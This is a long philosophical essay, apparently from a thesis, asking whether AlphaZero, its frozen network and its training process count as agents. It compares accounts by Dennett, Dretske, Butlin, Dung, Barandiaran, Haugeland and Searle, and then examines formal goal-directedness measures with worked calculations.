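In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three ways a human opponent could predict a chess computer's next move. In the physical stance, the opponent traces the electrical signals through the machine. In the design stance, the opponent learns the program and follows its instructions, assuming that every part does its job. In the intentional stance, the opponent works out the best move, given the computer's goals and information, and assumes that the computer will play it.

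Dennett thought that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for the first two methods, even for their own designers. He calls something an intentional system if we can explain and predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the computer "really" has beliefs, because the definition doesn't say that it does. Someone who talks instead about stored information and goal specifications will make the same predictions.

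The network combined with its search passes this test easily. In a later essay, *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett describes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an intentional system with beliefs and desires about the chessboard. Those beliefs and desires cover a narrow range, though. A grandmaster might lose on purpose to save a life or keep a promise, and we might blame one who refused to, but Deep Blue has no information about such things.

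KataGo's blindness to rings is a harder case. From the intentional stance, we would predict that a player who wants to win will save a large group, but KataGo often fails to save one that forms a ring. Dennett points out that when such a prediction fails, we usually revise the information we attribute to the system before we stop treating it as rational. So we can say that KataGo wrongly believes the ring is safe. But attributing this belief doesn't help us predict which other groups KataGo will misjudge. Wu suggests that the network counts the same liberties several times, a design-stance explanation that gives us some idea. In ordinary games, the intentional stance is still the only practical way to predict what KataGo will do.

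*Agents and Devices* (2018) uses AlphaGo's policy network as its example of a frozen network. Without search, the network only reacts to the current position. Yet a description of how it works would be little more than a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a lot. That description predicts the network's moves less reliably than the full system's. In the puzzles where Leela's network rejects a winning sacrifice, an observer could predict its move better by knowing that it prefers safe moves than by knowing that it "wants" to win.

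Dennett imagines explorers who find strange creatures on another planet. If natural selection shaped the creatures, the explorers can expect them to respond sensibly to danger and need, and can attribute beliefs and desires to them on that basis. Training justifies treating AlphaZero's network as an intentional system in the same way. The training process itself fits the intentional stance less well. Treating it as wanting a stronger player would have misled us about KataGo, because a coach who wanted the strongest possible player would look for weaknesses, whereas self-play went on for years without exposing KataGo's problem with rings.

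Critics say Dennett's test is too easy to pass. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every system in their simplified mathematical model can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. Even a falling stone could be said to "want" to reach the ground. Dennett's defenders can reply that the interpretation has to be useful. To predict the stone's path from its supposed goal, we would still have to explain why it prefers a parabola, which Newton's laws give us directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because describing its goal ("keep the room warm") is about as simple as describing its mechanism ("if the room is cold, start heating").

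This reply rules out stones but not endgame tablebases, the files that list the best move in every position with a few pieces. Nobody could predict a tablebase's play by memorising the file, but a strong enough analyst could do so by assuming that it aims for checkmate. The tablebase is therefore an intentional system. Dennett could accept this, since he claims only that treating it as one works, and he calls even the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial". But it would take a stricter test to show whether AlphaZero acts in a way that a list of stored answers doesn't.

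### What learning adds

The American philosopher Fred Dretske offers one. He held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that an internal state counts as a thought only if learning has given it control over behaviour. Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, restates the theory as three conditions that an output must meet to be an action:

1. The system has internal states of some type that are correlated with a feature of its environment.
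2. The system learns to produce this kind of output when it is in those states.
3. It learns to do so partly because the states are correlated with that feature.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The pellets taste good, so the bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state. The state now causes pecking partly because it was a reliable sign of pellets. In Dretske's terms, the bird pecks because it thinks there are red pellets in front of it.

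AlphaZero's network plausibly meets these conditions, and the combined system meets them through the network. McGrath and colleagues found activations correlated with king safety, and experiments on Leela's network showed that some of its internal states affect its choice of move. Training kept the weights that connected such states to good moves, and those moves were good partly because the states tracked something real about the position. However, nobody has shown for a single feature that an internal state tracks it, that this state affects the choice of move, and that training kept the connection because of the tracking.

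A tablebase fails Dretske's condition because it learned nothing. The king-safety score in the 2017 version of Stockfish fails for the same reason. The score rose and fell with the king's safety and affected which move the program played, but programmers wrote in that connection rather than the program learning it. Dretske's theory therefore separates AlphaZero from a tablebase, while Dennett's does not.

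During training, the player increasingly meets Dretske's conditions, but the procedure that adjusts its weights does not, because engineers wrote that procedure and it stays the same throughout.

Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should matter so much, when evolution or a designer could produce the same connection. The usual answer is that without the learning condition, plants and thermostats would be agents. The scarlet gilia, for instance, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so some state of the plant must track the season. Butlin admits that this answer is unsatisfying. It shows why someone might want the learning condition, but not why learning turns behaviour into action.

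Dretske himself would probably have denied that AlphaZero is an agent. In 1993 he argued that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because intelligence must come from learning, and artificial systems don't get their abilities that way. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed neural networks that learn. Dretske's claim is even harder to defend for AlphaZero, which began with random weights and was given no strategy.

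Butlin himself objects that the theory counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It developed internal patterns correlated with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, although it isn't pursuing any goal.

### Learning from the consequences of one's own moves

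On Butlin's account, an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. Second, that process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and serve to increase some particular kind of feedback over a whole episode. Butlin thinks the image classifier AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet's answer has no effect on which photograph comes next, so it can't learn to give one answer for the sake of a later one.

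He illustrates this with Q-learning, a method that DeepMind used to train a network called DQN on Atari video games. After each action, the system adjusts its estimate of that action's value in proportion to

R + γ · Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

where R is the immediate reward, Q(s′,a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, Q(s,a) is the old estimate, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an action has an estimated value of 0.2 and earns nothing at once, but leads to a situation where the best action is worth 0.8. With γ at 1, the sum is 0 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the estimate goes up. Over many episodes, credit for a reward passes back to the actions that prepared the way for it.

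AlphaZero's value output learns more simply, from the final result of each game. This resembles what Butlin calls Monte Carlo control, in which a system averages the rewards that followed each choice. He holds that Monte Carlo control is enough for agency, even though such a system never represents which situation each action led to.

Butlin also argues that a system does not stop being an agent when training ends and its weights are frozen. He sees some attraction in the view that an agent must be able to learn, but rejects it. He takes an action to be an output with the right kind of cause, and learning still causes what the frozen system does. By the same reasoning, a system becomes an agent gradually during training, as learning comes to explain more of its behaviour.

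Butlin excludes planners that rely entirely on a model supplied by a programmer, because they learn nothing. AlphaZero's programmers supply the rules for its search, but it learns to evaluate positions from its own games. The combined system therefore qualifies, although the 2017 Stockfish would not.

He also excludes mimics. If engineers record how an agent behaves and train a second network to copy it, the copy is not an agent, however well it performs. This gives different verdicts on networks that look much alike:

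- AlphaGo's first policy network learned to predict human moves, so it is a mimic.
- The copy that DeepMind improved through self-play learned from wins and losses in its own games, so it is an agent.
- AlphaZero's policy output learned to match the visit counts of a search, which looks like mimicry. But the search used the same network, in positions that the program had reached through its own play, and the results of those games shaped later searches. The training loop as a whole was sensitive to consequences, so the network probably qualifies.
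- The Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead had learned from searches run by an earlier Leela model. Its own moves had no influence on its training data, which seems to make it a mimic.

The verdict on Leela is awkward for Butlin because a network with exactly the same weights would be an agent if it had learned from its own games, even though the two would play identically and look ahead in the same way. Butlin accepts a similar consequence in a famous thought experiment, where an accident in a swamp, such as a lightning strike, produces a perfect replica of a living adult. He thinks the replica would not be an agent at first, because it would have no history of learning.

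His defence is that we can't tell AlexNet from DQN by looking only at what they do in the moment. Neither does much reasoning before it produces an output, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons. This is a good argument about networks that merely react, but it is less convincing for Leela's network, where blocking information about a future move can change the present one.

Someone who puts more weight on how a system works now might prefer the definition in *Agency as a functional kind* (2026). It takes the essential property of an agent to be the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, which means representing what would happen if it did one thing rather than another. AlphaZero's search does this thousands of times before each move. Leela's network seems to do some of it in hard puzzles, and under this definition it wouldn't matter whose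 games the network had learned from.

Butlin's account requires less than the psychologists' test of outcome devaluation. He says he isn't describing the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. A network with frozen weights that kept checkmating its opponents even once checkmate counted as a loss could still be an agent in his sense, acting out of habit.

### Agency by degrees

Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doubts that the question should get a single yes or no. He describes agency along five dimensions, and a system can score high on some and low on others.

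- Goal-directedness. At a minimum, attributing goals to the system must help us predict or understand it. Dung gives a chess engine as an example. A higher level requires the system to represent the value of outcomes separately from what its actions lead to, and to combine the two when it chooses.
- Autonomy. The system starts its own behaviour and, at a higher level, relies on what it has learned more than on what its designers built in.
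- Efficacy. It affects the world without someone else having to step in.
- Planning. It has learned to do things for the sake of later results, and the further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
- Intentionality. It acts for reasons, which on Dung's proposal involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

AlphaZero with its search does well on goal-directedness, because the search works out where each move leads and evaluates the resulting positions. Dung also says that knowing AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search is enough to credit it with some ability to plan. The frozen network alone scores lower on both goal-directedness and planning. For Dung, one system has more agency than another if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on one, so AlphaZero with search has more agency than its network alone.

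If someone scrambled a few of the network's weights halfway through training, further training would probably restore its strength, which suggests minimal goal-directedness in the training process. The process also learns, which the frozen network no longer does. But it doesn't compare possible future networks before it adjusts the weights, so it scores very low on planning.

Dung and Butlin disagree about intentionality. In "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency", a *Mind & Language* article that Dung quotes, Butlin argues that some systems already act for reasons, meaning that they act on facts that count in favour of their actions. These systems learn a model of how their actions change the environment, then use the model and the value of different states to choose what to do. MuZero, which learns its own model of a game, fits this description better than AlphaZero.

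Dung replies that this only renames the higher level of goal-directedness. The definition he adopts requires that a belief be able to combine with different desires. AlphaZero's evaluations do this badly because one number is both a prediction of the result and a measure of how good the position is. KataGo comes a little closer, since it predicts the winner and the score separately and its search can weigh them differently without retraining. Neither program can reflect on why it prefers a move.

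Dung says that a system lacks even minimal efficacy if it only gives information to a person who then acts on it. By this standard, AlphaGo had none in its match against Lee, because a DeepMind researcher placed its stones. Leela's network had a little efficacy when Sandmann and colleagues ran it as a bot on Lichess, because its moves took effect directly. This makes agency depend partly on who moves the stones, which is strange, but Dung would say that it affects only one of five dimensions of agency. He accepts the same consequence for people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes.

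Dung does set a minimum for agency, which gives some reply to a critic who says this approach avoids the original question. A system with no goal-directedness at all, such as a table or a pocket calculator, is not an agent. Dung borrows this minimum from Dennett, so a tablebase would probably meet it, but it would score zero for learning and planning. For AlphaZero, such a profile is probably more useful than a yes-or-no verdict, because people who disagree about whether AlphaZero is an agent often agree about what it can do.

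### Norms that come from the system itself

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), start from living cells rather than from computers. They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. It must meet three conditions:

1. Individuality: the system itself, rather than an observer, marks off where it ends and its environment begins.
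2. Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment.
3. Normativity: it regulates what it does by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

Their examples show why all three conditions are needed. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their own tremors, but the tremors don't follow any norm, so they are not actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten benefits but doesn't bring about the result. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions because it builds its own membrane, powers its own movement, and will die if it doesn't find enough to eat.

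An agent can meet the asymmetry condition with only occasional control over what happens. Someone who dives off a cliff falls in much the same way as someone who slips, but the diver brought about the change from standing to falling. AlphaZero probably meets the condition, because each of its moves changes what its opponent can do.

AlphaZero does not meet the individuality condition, because nothing in the program determines which of the three things called AlphaZero is the individual. People set its boundary in different places depending on what they want to explain, whereas a bacterium makes and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

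AlphaZero also fails the normativity condition. Barandiaran and colleagues say a system doesn't meet this condition just because an observer judges it by the observer's own standards. Winning is good for AlphaZero only in the sense that its designers wanted it to win. Losing the fourth game to Lee did not change AlphaGo's weights or affect its continued existence.

The training process comes closer, because patterns of weights that lead to wins tend to survive and those that lead to losses tend to disappear. But the process doesn't keep itself going by producing good players. It stops when the engineers have scheduled it to, and it would run just as well with the reward reversed, producing networks that were very good at losing.

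People often act for reasons that have nothing to do with staying alive, and sometimes against their survival, as hunger strikers do. On this account of agency, such actions can still count, because norms can belong to psychological or cultural ways of life as well as to metabolism. A social norm can become someone's own if success or failure then makes a difference to them. Lee learned from other people that winning matters in Go, but losing to AlphaGo affected how he saw himself as a player. No comparable change took place in AlphaGo.

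Barandiaran and colleagues don't exclude machines on principle. They say that agency is not restricted to living organisms, and Barbara Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that being alive is not one of their conditions. She argues that this approach allows for autonomous agency even in systems that include humans. The Leela project might be a candidate, since it depends on volunteers who donate computing time and are presumably more willing to do so while the program plays well. But if the project sustains itself partly by winning, it still does so mostly through the people in it.

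### Caring about the result

John Haugeland, an American philosopher, complained in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought they had no stake in what they were doing. His objection was not to the material they were made of. *Semantic engines* (Haugeland 1981) defines AI by whether its makers specify it as a computational structure, and says that the choice between living tissue and semiconductors is not the crucial issue.

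Time's essay *How Hard Is Chess* makes a similar complaint about Deep Blue. It says the computer can win at chess "but not because it wants to", and is neither happy when it wins nor sad when it loses. The same is presumably true of AlphaZero in all three senses of the name. Losing changes the network's weights during training, but there is no reason to think the change is bad for the network.

However, a person can act without caring about the result. A bored uncle playing chess with his nephew may not mind who wins, but he still chooses his moves deliberately. Haugeland's defenders can answer that the game matters to the uncle because he cares about something else, such as keeping the child amused. AlphaZero has no further concern that would make the game matter to it in this way.

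This answer makes the requirement more plausible but harder to apply. If caring means having feelings, we can't say whether a system acts until we know whether it is conscious. If caring only means adjusting one's behaviour to protect what is at stake, KataGo shows a little of it whenever its search finds that a group is in danger and it plays the move that saves the group. Haugeland wanted more than the second kind of caring and didn't obviously mean just the first, so his condition must be stated more clearly before we can use it to decide difficult cases, though AlphaZero is probably not one of them.

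### Symbols that mean something only to us

John Searle's paper *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980) argues that running a program could never amount to understanding. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions and passes back more symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any Chinese.

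The same set-up works for Go. With enough paper and time, someone who had never heard of the game could do the calculations for AlphaGo's network and search by hand. They would beat a champion without knowing they were playing a game. If understanding Go requires more than carrying out these calculations, AlphaGo doesn't understand it either. The argument applies equally to the frozen network and the training process, since both are programs. The argument counts against agency only if acting requires states that mean something to the system itself.

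A common reply to Searle is that the whole arrangement of person, instructions and paper might understand Chinese even if the person, who is just one part of it, doesn't. Searle rejected this, arguing that he could memorise the instructions and still not understand Chinese.

Board games offer another reply to the Chinese room argument. The Chinese word for "hamburger" refers to something outside the room, which the person inside has never connected with the word. But almost everything there is to know about a knight in chess is how it moves and what it can do on the board, and AlphaZero's calculations reflect all of that. So it is less obvious that AlphaZero's symbols for a knight mean something only to us. It is much more plausible that winning means something only to us, because the program represents a win as the number +1, and any importance beyond that comes from people.

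Dennett partly agrees with Searle here. He says that someone who owns an English encyclopedia but can't read English doesn't possess the information in it in the way a chess computer must possess the information it uses. But Dennett thinks that using the information to choose sensible moves is enough to possess it in this way, whereas Searle designed his Chinese room to show that it isn't.

### The verdicts compared

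The table applies each account to the three things that "AlphaZero" can mean. An asterisk marks a verdict that follows fairly directly from the philosopher's text. The other verdicts are inferences.

| Account | Frozen network | Network with search | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Yes | Yes* | Doubtful |
| Dretske | Yes | Yes | Only the player that is learning |
| Butlin | Yes, if it learned from its own games | Yes* | Only the player that is learning |
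| Dung | To a low degree | To a higher degree* | To a low degree |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No* | No* | No |
| Haugeland | No | No | No |
| Searle | No | No | No |

The verdicts for Dretske apply his conditions as Butlin restates them, and ignore his own doubts about artificial intelligence.

These philosophers could agree on every fact about how AlphaZero works and still fill in the table differently. They disagree partly about whether an agent's goals may come from someone else. Dennett says that a system's origin doesn't affect whether we can treat it as an intentional system, and Butlin accepts a reward chosen by designers, but Barandiaran and colleagues do not. An outside origin seems a weak reason to deny that a goal belongs to a system. Our thirst comes from evolution, and people work hard to meet targets their employers set. People can sometimes give up such goals, while AlphaZero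 can't, but a rat can't decide to stop being hungry either, and most of us would still say that it acts when it looks for food.

None of these accounts clearly requires an agent to be learning while it acts, and there is a good reason not to require it. Suppose engineers switch off the weight updates between two moves of a training game. The program will choose the same next move, through the same search, as it would have with the updates on. It would be odd to count the move before the switch as an action but not the move after it.

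The deepest disagreement is over whether anything has to matter to the system. Accounts that exclude every game player generally require this, and most accounts that admit some do not. Searle's objection is an exception because it is about meaning, and it would apply even to a machine that behaved as if it cared. AlphaZero shows that a system can be extremely good at choosing moves for their consequences without being better or worse off for the result. That is a good reason to drop the requirement if we want the concept of agency in order to predict and explain behaviour, but a good reason to keep it if we want to know whom we can wrong or hold responsible.

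Several philosophers have proposed that agency could give a being moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues treat "robust agency" as one possible route to moral status, and discuss reinforcement learning systems such as MuZero as steps towards it. If pursuing a goal and planning were enough, a chess engine on a phone would already have moral status, and we would need a good reason to delete it. That is hard to believe, so the engine is a fair counterexample to the simplest version of the proposal. Dung agrees that minimal goal-directedness is not sufficient, because it doesn't follow from having goals that a being's interests matter to it, and he makes a similar point about planning. Butlin notes in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that the capacity for experiences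 that feel good or bad is arguably sufficient for moral status and may be necessary. If it is necessary, agency alone is not enough. But Dung also considers the view that a being's interests begin to matter once it can reflect on them and endorse them. A chess engine can't do this, so it isn't a counterexample to that view.

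## Do formal tests of goal-directedness count a game player as an agent?

Dennett's test depends on how useful it is to treat a system as having goals, but he gives no way to calculate that usefulness. Researchers have since proposed formal tests that rely on a calculation or an experiment instead of a judgement. None of the papers discussed here reports trying its test on a Go or chess program, so we have to infer AlphaZero's result from the definitions.

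### Does a goal predict better than a rule?

*Agents and Devices* compares two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A device description is a rule giving the system's response to each situation. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best available action for reaching it. An observer who starts out undecided can then apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

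Here A is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and D is the same average over all the device rules. If A is 0.002 and D is 0.0005, the system has an 80% probability of being an agent.

The researchers tried this on a triangle that they moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. Each device rule determined the triangle's next step from its last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable as the device description. When it ran in circles, the device description was more than 100 million times as probable. Even when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the agent description was nearly 100,000 times as probable.

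The paper mentions AlphaGo's policy network only as an informal example. An actual calculation would be much harder for Go than for the grid, because finding A requires knowing which moves are best for winning, and nobody knows that for most Go positions. KataGo's choices could stand in for the best moves, but the result would then partly measure agreement with KataGo.

The observer also has to decide what counts as a device rule. If any computer program is allowed, a rule can include the instruction "find the best move for this goal". The device description then never needs to be much longer than the agent description, which limits how far the evidence can favour an agent. One remedy is to penalise programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty doesn't apply to the search in the agent description, so almost anything may then look like an agent. To compensate, the researchers suggest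 a heavier penalty on complicated goals. For a player that searches as much as AlphaGo, whether it counts as an agent could depend on how the observer penalises computation.

### Would the player change if its moves had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would stop the water as well as something that was trying to. The paper's own test is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

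The main example is a mouse on ice that can head left or right. It ends up where it was heading 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so heading right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and let the mouse learn this over many trials, heading right succeeds 30% of the time and heading left 70%. A mouse that switches to heading left passes the test.

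The same method can separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it uses as a means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. A mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting to changes in how slippery the ice is, which shows that it valued its position as a means. Similarly, if a coin toss decided every game, AlphaZero's training would no longer adapt the player to changes in how pieces capture, because captures mattered only for their effect on the result.

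Kenton and colleagues conclude that a reinforcement learning system's training process is an agent, but that the trained policy in general is not. By this standard, AlphaZero's training process is an agent because it would produce a different player if the rules changed, whereas the frozen network would play as before. Most of the philosophers reached nearly the opposite verdict, favouring the player over the process that trained it. Kenton and colleagues also count a thermostat as an agent only together with its design process, because the thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently. By the same reasoning, a tablebase is an agent only together with its programmers.

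They don't discuss systems that search while they play. If engineers changed the rules that AlphaZero's search uses, for example by making checkmate a loss, the network and search together would partly adapt, mainly near the end of a game.

The test allows experimenters to inform a system of the change. For people, an explanation in words is enough, and editing the rules seems a fair equivalent for AlphaZero, because the engineers change one rule and the search works out which moves to change. A sceptic could say that the engineers did the adapting, but that objection applies better to a tablebase, for which they would have to compute a whole new file.

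KataGo's network is a harder case because it can respond to a change in the komi, White's compensation for moving second, without any change to its weights. Whether this counts as adapting depends on how the modeller labels the komi. The method separates ordinary variables, such as the position of a stone, from mechanisms, the settings that determine how those variables affect one another. If the komi is labelled a mechanism, the network changes how it plays when a mechanism changes, so it may count as an agent. If the komi is labelled an ordinary variable, the network follows one fixed rule that takes the komi into account, so it doesn't count.

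MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, using the example of a mouse that can see where the cheese is. They show that the test counts the mouse as an agent in one diagram but not in another, although both diagrams represent essentially the same causal structure. The objection is serious for the frozen network but less so for the training process, which can also adapt to changes that no existing network receives as input.

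The number of agents can also depend on how much detail the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues consider a common design in which an "actor" follows the advice of a "critic", which learns to predict rewards accurately. A detailed diagram of this design contains two agents with different objectives, while a coarser one contains a single agent that seeks reward. AlphaZero's policy and value outputs have roughly similar roles, so a detailed enough model of its training might also contain more than one agent.

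All of these examples are thought experiments on small diagrams. The proof that the method correctly identifies agents assumes that agents always choose optimally, which no Go program does.

### How much does wanting to win explain?

MacDermott and colleagues give goal-directedness a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. They propose a utility, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. They then imagine players that pursue this utility with varying skill and are otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best-fitting imaginary player predicts the real player's choices than random guessing does.

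For a single choice, the imaginary player picks move a with probability

p(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(b))

The sum covers all the legal moves b, and U(a) is the expected utility of move a. This formula is known as a softmax. When β is 0, every move is equally likely, and as β grows, the player picks the best move more and more reliably. The score is

max over β of the average of [ln p(a) − ln(1/n)]

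where n is the number of legal moves and the average is over the real player's choices. Because it uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Over a whole game, the terms for successive moves add up, so longer games allow higher scores.

Suppose a player has four legal moves, only one of them wins, and the player chooses it 90% of the time. The best-fitting imaginary player also chooses it 90% of the time. That requires e^β = 27, since 27 / (27 + 3) = 0.9, and leaves a probability of 1/30 for each losing move. The average logarithm is then

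0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln(1/30) = −0.43

Random guessing gives ln(1/4) = −1.39, so the score is 0.95 after rounding. A player that always found the winning move would score 1.39, the maximum with four moves to choose from.

The same choices score differently if we propose a different utility. Suppose the winning move and one of the losing moves give check, and the player divides the remaining 10% equally among the three losing moves. If we propose that the player only wants to give check, the best-fitting imaginary player gives each checking move a probability of about 47% and each of the others about 3%, and the score falls to 0.45. Winning explains the choices better, although wanting to give check still explains them much better than chance.

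A tablebase would score the full 1.39 in this position, but less than the maximum in some others. If three of the four moves win and the tablebase always plays the same one, its score for winning is only 0.29, because the goal of winning doesn't explain why it plays that move rather than the other two. A utility that rewards quicker wins would break many of these ties. No player can outscore a tablebase where only one move is best, so a high score isn't enough for agency if we think a list of stored answers isn't an agent.

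A player that consistently loses can score as high as one that consistently wins. If exactly one of four moves loses and a player always picks it, the score for the goal of winning is again 1.39, because β can be negative. The researchers point out that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and the score is meant to detect behavior that isn't accidental. Putting a minus sign in front of the score when a player does worse than chance would distinguish the two cases.

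The researchers tested the score on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the player towards it. The best possible player scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, 16.8 when it was three squares and 18.9 when it was four. An easier goal generally gives less evidence that a player is pursuing it, because more ways of playing reach it.

Late in a Go game, when almost any sensible move wins, a player's choices add little to its goal-directedness score for winning, but they can still help to compare possible goals. For example, AlphaGo wasted points when it was ahead, which would lower its score for the goal of winning by the largest possible margin.

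The method can also search for whichever utility fits best. In Go, the final margin determines who wins, so any goal about the result can be rewritten as a goal about the margin. The goal of winning, for example, gives a utility of 1 to every positive margin and 0 to the rest. A general theorem by MacDermott and colleagues implies that a program whose only goal was to win would score at least as high for "some goal about the margin" as for "some goal about the result". To learn whether a program aims for more points, we would have to look beyond the score and check whether the best-fitting utility keeps rising with the margin.

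Scores also depend on which positions the player reaches. In ordinary games, KataGo would presumably score well on the goal of winning, but it would do much worse in games where an adversary lures it into forming a ring. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical players can get very different scores if their first moves lead to different parts of the game. They suggest testing players under changed conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, to distinguish real goals from ones that only fit the player's moves in the usual positions.

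### A measure that doesn't name the goal

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid having to propose a particular goal. They consider a policy, meaning a complete rule for choosing actions, and compare two ways of producing it:

G = P(policy | chosen to do well on a random reward) / P(policy | picked at random)

In a world with ten situations and four actions in each, there are 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million, so picking one at random produces a particular policy about once in a million tries. If picking a random reward and then choosing a good policy for it produces that same policy once in 10,000 tries, G is about 105.

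A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which are given in only a few situations, in the numerator of the fraction and rewards spread over every situation in the denominator. A policy that does well on sparse rewards usually has to look further ahead. Chess is an extreme case because AlphaZero receives no reward until the game ends.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a large system. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier, a program that estimates which method produced a given policy. If the classifier assigns probability p to the first method, and the two methods were equally likely beforehand, G is p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a G of 4.

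The definition concerns only what a policy does, but the classifier can also use a network's activations. Xu and Rivera tried this with copies of Meta's language model Llama-2-7B that they further trained on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or piece of a word), and others from one random token in each text. A classifier trained on the activations from one set of problems could also largely tell the two kinds of copies apart when they were trained on another set.

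The classifier may have detected only how much of the text each model learned from. There is little reason to think a model trained on one token has more of a goal than one trained on all of them. The tests on 10,000 small, randomly generated worlds are closer to the definition. Policies chosen for a reward tended to stay in one place less often and to keep more situations within reach, and the classifier could use these differences.

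It isn't clear whether a classifier that separates sparse from dense training signals should label AlphaZero's training sparse or dense. The reward is sparse, but the policy output has a target in every position, the share of search visits each move received. AlphaGo's first policy network also had a target in every position, the move a human played. The classifier might therefore group AlphaZero's policy with a network that only imitates people.

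### Do the scores describe the player or the model?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system, and that the model depends on the researchers' choices.

They argue, in part, that a goal can always be specified more finely. A tennis player might want to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin, and the same shots could serve both aims. Evidence can sometimes distinguish two such goals. AlphaGo's wasted points, for example, are evidence that it aims to win rather than to win by as much as possible. But "win" and "win within 1,000 moves" fit AlphaGo's games equally well, and we could invent endless conditions like this.

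Opponents also make goal-directedness harder to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese, so that each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. Go and chess are contests of this kind, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by having the player face a fixed program, whose replies would count as part of the environment. The score would then apply only to games against that program.

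They also doubt that looking inside a network would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. They conclude that very different weights can implement the same goal. But this is weak evidence against looking inside in general, because the classifier used raw weights and not activations. Probes of activations did find planned routes in the network that plays Sokoban, although a plan is not the same as a goal.

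McGregor and colleagues prove that every system in their model fits some combination of goals and beliefs, which gives the objection some support. They also prove that such a description can uniquely identify a system if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it always responds the same way to the same history. A music box would meet this condition, just as a chess program that always plays the same move in the same position would.

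Defenders of the scores can accept much of this. MacDermott and colleagues already warned that their score depends heavily on which outcomes researchers consider, and they recommend treating it as evidence about goal-directedness. They also allow researchers to leave a player's own moves out of the proposed goal, because otherwise any player that never varied its choices could get the maximum score for "wanting" to make exactly those moves. McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength of their approach that several descriptions can fit one system, because they regard the intentional stance as a choice the observer makes.

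The defenders are right that a score can depend on the observer's choices and still measure something about the player. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but speedometers are still useful. Once researchers have fixed the positions, the opponent and the goals they want to compare, the player's choices determine the scores. In the four-move example, winning explains the choices better than giving check does, whoever does the calculation. Such scores can be used to compare two proposed goals, but they can't establish that the player has a goal in the sense that a person does.

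Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. But they would rather observe how behaviour develops in realistic simulations, which doesn't require defining a goal beforehand. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a high score justifies saying that a system really has the goal.

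### A test that chess would allow

The main practical obstacle is that full chess and Go have too many positions for researchers to calculate MacDermott and colleagues' score exactly. They would have to work backwards from the end of a game through every position. MacDermott and colleagues admit that the calculation may be intractable in large settings.

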